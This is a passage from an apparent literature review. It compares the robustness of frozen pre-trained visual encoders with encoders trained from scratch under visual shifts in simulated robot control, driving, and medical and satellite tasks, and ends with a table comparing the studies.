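The from-scratch encoders did clearly better, but their training images had been altered in ways that resembled the test. Without such strong alterations, they were about as robust as the two frozen encoders whose pre-training had not changed colours. The ImageNet encoder, whose pre-training had included colour changes, was more robust. So most of the gap in the table seems to come from the altered training images rather than the random starting weights. In the digit experiments, by contrast, the ResNet-50 trained from scratch on only clean images was robust to mild noise.

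Hansen and colleagues also altered the colours while training a policy on frozen features, but it did not help much. One would expect this if the weakness were in the encoder, because training the policy does not change the encoder.

Fine-tuning helped on some tasks where the visuals didn't change between training and testing, but only when the training images were randomly moved by small amounts. On tasks with a simulated hand, it raised the success rate of R3M, an encoder pre-trained on video, from 64.0% to 80.5%, compared with 63.1% for training from scratch. Without the random movement, fine-tuning lowered R3M's success rate to 55.5%. These results suggest that frozen features fit the simulations poorly, but they don't show that fine-tuning makes a policy more robust to visual changes.

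### Training from scratch wins under small changes

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied robots that learn by trial and error and build a model of their surroundings to plan with. The ten simulated tasks included stacking cubes, plugging in a charger and picking up objects in a maze of rooms. The researchers froze the pre-trained encoders, which included CLIP and DINOv2, and trained a linear layer on top. In most tasks, they varied colours, sizes or shapes, trained on 80% of the variations and tested on the rest.

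Encoders trained from scratch did best on average under these changes, but they also matched or beat the pre-trained ones in most of the training environments. Their advantage under shift may therefore have carried over from training. This differs from the digits, where the two kinds of network performed equally well until noise was added.

One control suggests that pre-training on photographs was not the main problem. Schneider and colleagues pre-trained some encoders to reconstruct images from the task itself, then froze them, and these still did worse than encoders trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that learning a model of the world and a policy at the same time makes it harder to adapt to fixed features. Agents with frozen features also predicted reward less accurately, and agents with larger reward errors tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.66). A digit classifier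 doesn't predict rewards, so this explanation may not apply to it.

The systems differed in more than their encoders. In one of the two learning methods, the from-scratch version learned by reconstructing images, while the pre-trained version reconstructed only the frozen features. Reconstructing images might preserve details that the features had already lost.

### Pre-training wins under large ones

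Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, repeated part of this work with harder shifts. In their first test, a robot arm had to pick up unfamiliar objects from slightly different positions. The encoder trained from scratch did best, as in the earlier study. But this shift lowered the return by an average of only 4.7% across all encoders, so it hardly tested robustness.

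The next test used a table of darker wood. The table's appearance had never changed in training. The policy with the from-scratch encoder began to turn its camera away from the table, and its return fell by 106%, on a scale where 0 is the return from random actions, so it did worse than random. The return of the best pre-trained system, a DINOv2 encoder with only its last quarter of layers fine-tuned, fell by 28%.

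A simulated driving task gave a similar result. All the training took place in bright, clear weather:

| Encoder | Loss in cloud, rain and fog | Loss in darkness and heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 79% | 87% |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 6% | 33% |

Fully fine-tuned encoders did not keep this advantage. They failed on the new table, and on the road they handled the milder weather but not the worst conditions. Freezing the encoder seems to have helped here, although it may have contributed to the brittleness on digits. The simulated scenes look much more like photographs than digits do, so the pre-trained features were probably better suited to them.

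Jones and colleagues trained each system only three times. The from-scratch encoder was a convolutional network with 5.1 million parameters, while the pre-trained encoders were transformers with 21 million and 88 million parameters and received larger images. Some of the difference in results could come from the architecture.

Still, the two studies are compatible. Schneider and colleagues' agents had trained with many colours, so a new colour was not a new kind of change, but the table texture and the weather in the harder tests were. This fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule about unfamiliar inputs and resembles the results on rotated digits, where pre-training helped only at large angles. Noise on digits remains the exception, because pre-training did harm even though clean digits contain no noise.

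### Similar data and better use of frozen features

In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) found it only partly true that encoders trained on videos of people handling objects suit robots especially well. We would expect them to if the distance between the pre-training data and the task explains brittleness. The researchers trained policies on 15 frozen encoders for ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave or hammering a nail, then changed the lighting or textures or added distracting objects.

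Two of the encoders designed for robots did very well in the training scenes, but under the visual changes the best robot-specific encoder ranked only seventh overall, behind encoders with more standard pre-training. Relevant data evidently don't guarantee robustness. Burns and colleagues found that, among transformers, how well the encoder's attention separated objects from their background was a better predictor of robustness. This property may matter less for noisy digits, which have no background objects to ignore. Their comparison ranks pre-trained encoders against one another, so it doesn't show how a network trained from scratch would have done.

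Other work suggests that part of the problem is how the policy uses the features. *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies using pre-trained encoders can fail after even minor changes to a scene. Adding a small trained module that selects features from task-relevant parts of the image made the policies more robust. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025) tested such a module with 14 pre-trained encoders and also found that it helped when the lighting or background changed. The frozen features must have contained useful information that simpler policies did not use. But selecting parts of an image is better suited to handling a distracting background, and would do less against noise that covers every pixel.

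### Medical and satellite images

In Miller and colleagues' satellite experiments and *nnFoundation*'s tests on medical scans, pre-trained networks were more accurate under shift than networks trained from scratch. Neither result isolates the effect of mild pixel noise on a linear probe.

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) adapted more than 31,000 networks to a wide range of tasks, including some that used tissue slides and satellite photographs. They either fine-tuned the whole network or trained only its final layer. They then applied 17 artificial corruptions, each at five strengths, to the ordinary test images.

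Accuracy on the corrupted images largely tracked accuracy on clean ones, whereas accuracy under natural shifts also depended on other factors. An overall pattern across thousands of networks and many corruptions can hide a large failure on one task with one corruption, so the link between clean and corrupted accuracy doesn't necessarily contradict the digit experiments, in which networks with similar clean accuracy reacted very differently to noise. All the networks Wenzel and colleagues tested were pre-trained, so their results can't show whether networks trained from scratch would have been more robust.

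### How closely the studies match the digit experiment

The table below starts with the digit experiment, then lists studies that included networks trained from scratch, and ends with those that did not.

| Study | Task and shift | Use of the pre-trained encoder | Better under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Digits with pixel noise | Frozen, linear classifier | From scratch |
| Schneider and colleagues | Simulated control with new colours, sizes and objects | Frozen, linear layer | From scratch on average |
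| Hansen and colleagues | Simulated control with new colours and backgrounds | Frozen | From scratch, if trained on strongly altered images |
| Jones and colleagues | Grasping and driving with new textures and weather | Frozen, partly or fully fine-tuned | From scratch under small changes, pre-trained under large ones |
| Geirhos and colleagues | Photographs with noise and other distortions | Mostly whole networks trained for ImageNet | Networks trained on more data |
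| *DINOv3* | Photographs with 15 corruptions | Frozen, linear classifier | No from-scratch baseline |
| Burns and colleagues | Simulated manipulation with new lighting, textures and objects | Frozen | No from-scratch baseline |
| Wenzel and colleagues | Many tasks with 17 corruptions | Final layer only or full fine-tuning | No from-scratch baseline |

Schneider and colleagues used the most similar method, but their shifts did not degrade the images. Geirhos and colleagues tested noise, but on photographs, where the task is much closer to the pre-training data. Training from scratch can therefore beat frozen encoders outside the digit experiments, but none of these other studies shows mild pixel noise causing this.
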